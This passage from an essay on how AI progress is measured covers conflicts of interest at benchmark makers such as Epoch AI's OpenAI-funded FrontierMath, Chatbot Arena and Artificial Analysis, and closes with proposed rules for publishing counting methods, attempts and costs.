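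There is less evidence about behaviour. *Evolving DORA*, published by ASCB, the cell biology society at whose meeting the declaration began, cites a 2019 study in which 40% of research-intensive institutions in the United States and Canada still mentioned the impact factor in their review, promotion and tenure documents. Without a similar count from before 2013, that figure can't show how much the declaration changed.

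The clearest change is at the European Research Council, a large public funder. After signing, it told applicants not to put impact factors beside their lists of publications (Research Professional News, *Prominence of top EU funder could trigger others to change their assessment*). That changes what reviewers see, though many of them will know which journals have high impact factors anyway. The reforms have changed some written rules, but there is little evidence on whether they changed who gets hired or funded. If AI analysts adopt the same principles, there will probably be a similar gap between changes in written rules and evidence of changes in practice.

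### Who pays for the count

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December, on the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored a record of about 25% on the benchmark. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

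Outsiders could not check that promise, but Epoch AI withheld some solutions, which allows a partial test. Suppose a developer has seen the solutions to 250 of 300 problems, and its model solves 50% of those and 30% of the other 50. The 20-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it would be good evidence of leakage if the two groups were equally hard. A gap of 5 points could easily be luck, so a small hidden set can reveal wholesale memorisation but not modest help from the solutions.

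Funding did not stop Epoch AI from reporting in April 2025 that the public version of o3 scored about 10%, far below the announced figure, although the model version and settings also differed. Disclosing the funding late did more damage than the funding itself, because for over a month readers did not know they had a reason to ask about its influence.

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in April 2025, raised $100 million from investors and later began selling evaluation services to model developers. It therefore ranks models made by its own customers, and could lose money if a ranking upset the largest of them. But the unequal private testing that Singh and colleagues documented took place in the months before Arena became a company, when it already depended on developers for models to test. Arena adopted some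 of its safeguards after it became a company.

Grading can also introduce dependence. In one of its tests, Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges, and it also ranks all three companies. It uses a panel to reduce any bias towards a judge's own model family. The panel is less effective against a bias that all the judges share, and developers outside the three have no judge of their own. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of its graders, and scores rose slightly although the models had not changed.

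Evaluators who choose not to depend on companies can test fewer models. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI reports results only for models it can run, which excludes any that a developer keeps for internal use.

| Who counts | Can verify | Cannot verify, or cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Internal models, failed runs, the number of attempts | Anything, to a reader who does not already trust it |
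| An evaluator with company access | Whether the company's claims match its records | Whatever the company withholds or redacts, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence |
| An outsider with public data | Papers, patents, released models, formal proofs | Internal models, private attempts, the compute behind a secretive release |

An outsider can usually do the counting for released models, but only someone with access can check progress inside a company. The terms of that access then matter more than the evaluator's good intentions. A contract that lets the evaluator publish its conclusion and say how much the company removed is better than a general promise of openness.

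### Rules that the cases support

Whoever compiles an indicator should publish the counting rules before counting, and announce any changes before knowing who benefits. When Artificial Analysis changes its weights, it could score the same models under the old and new versions and publish both, as statisticians do when they update the basket of goods behind a price index. Readers could then tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from more generous scoring.

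Old snapshots should stay public. Readers can see the revisions to Stanford HAI's total for notable models, and to India's place in 2023, only because the earlier figures are still available.

Counting in a second unit is an easy check, provided the two units do not share a fault. Lines of code and commits would both have shown a boom among developers who adopted AI, while releases rose by only 30%. For composite indicators, the OECD recommends changing the weights, scaling, method of combination and list of indicators together, many times, and reporting the range of ranks each country gets. If a country's rank varies from 5th to 16th, a headline should not give it a single rank.

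Every announced success should come with the number of attempts and their cost. The number of Erdős conjectures a model resolved, for example, means little without the number it tried and the money spent. Companies have little reason to volunteer these figures. Test hosts are better placed to supply them because they see every entry. Arena could now publish the number of private variants beside each model's score without asking developers for new data.
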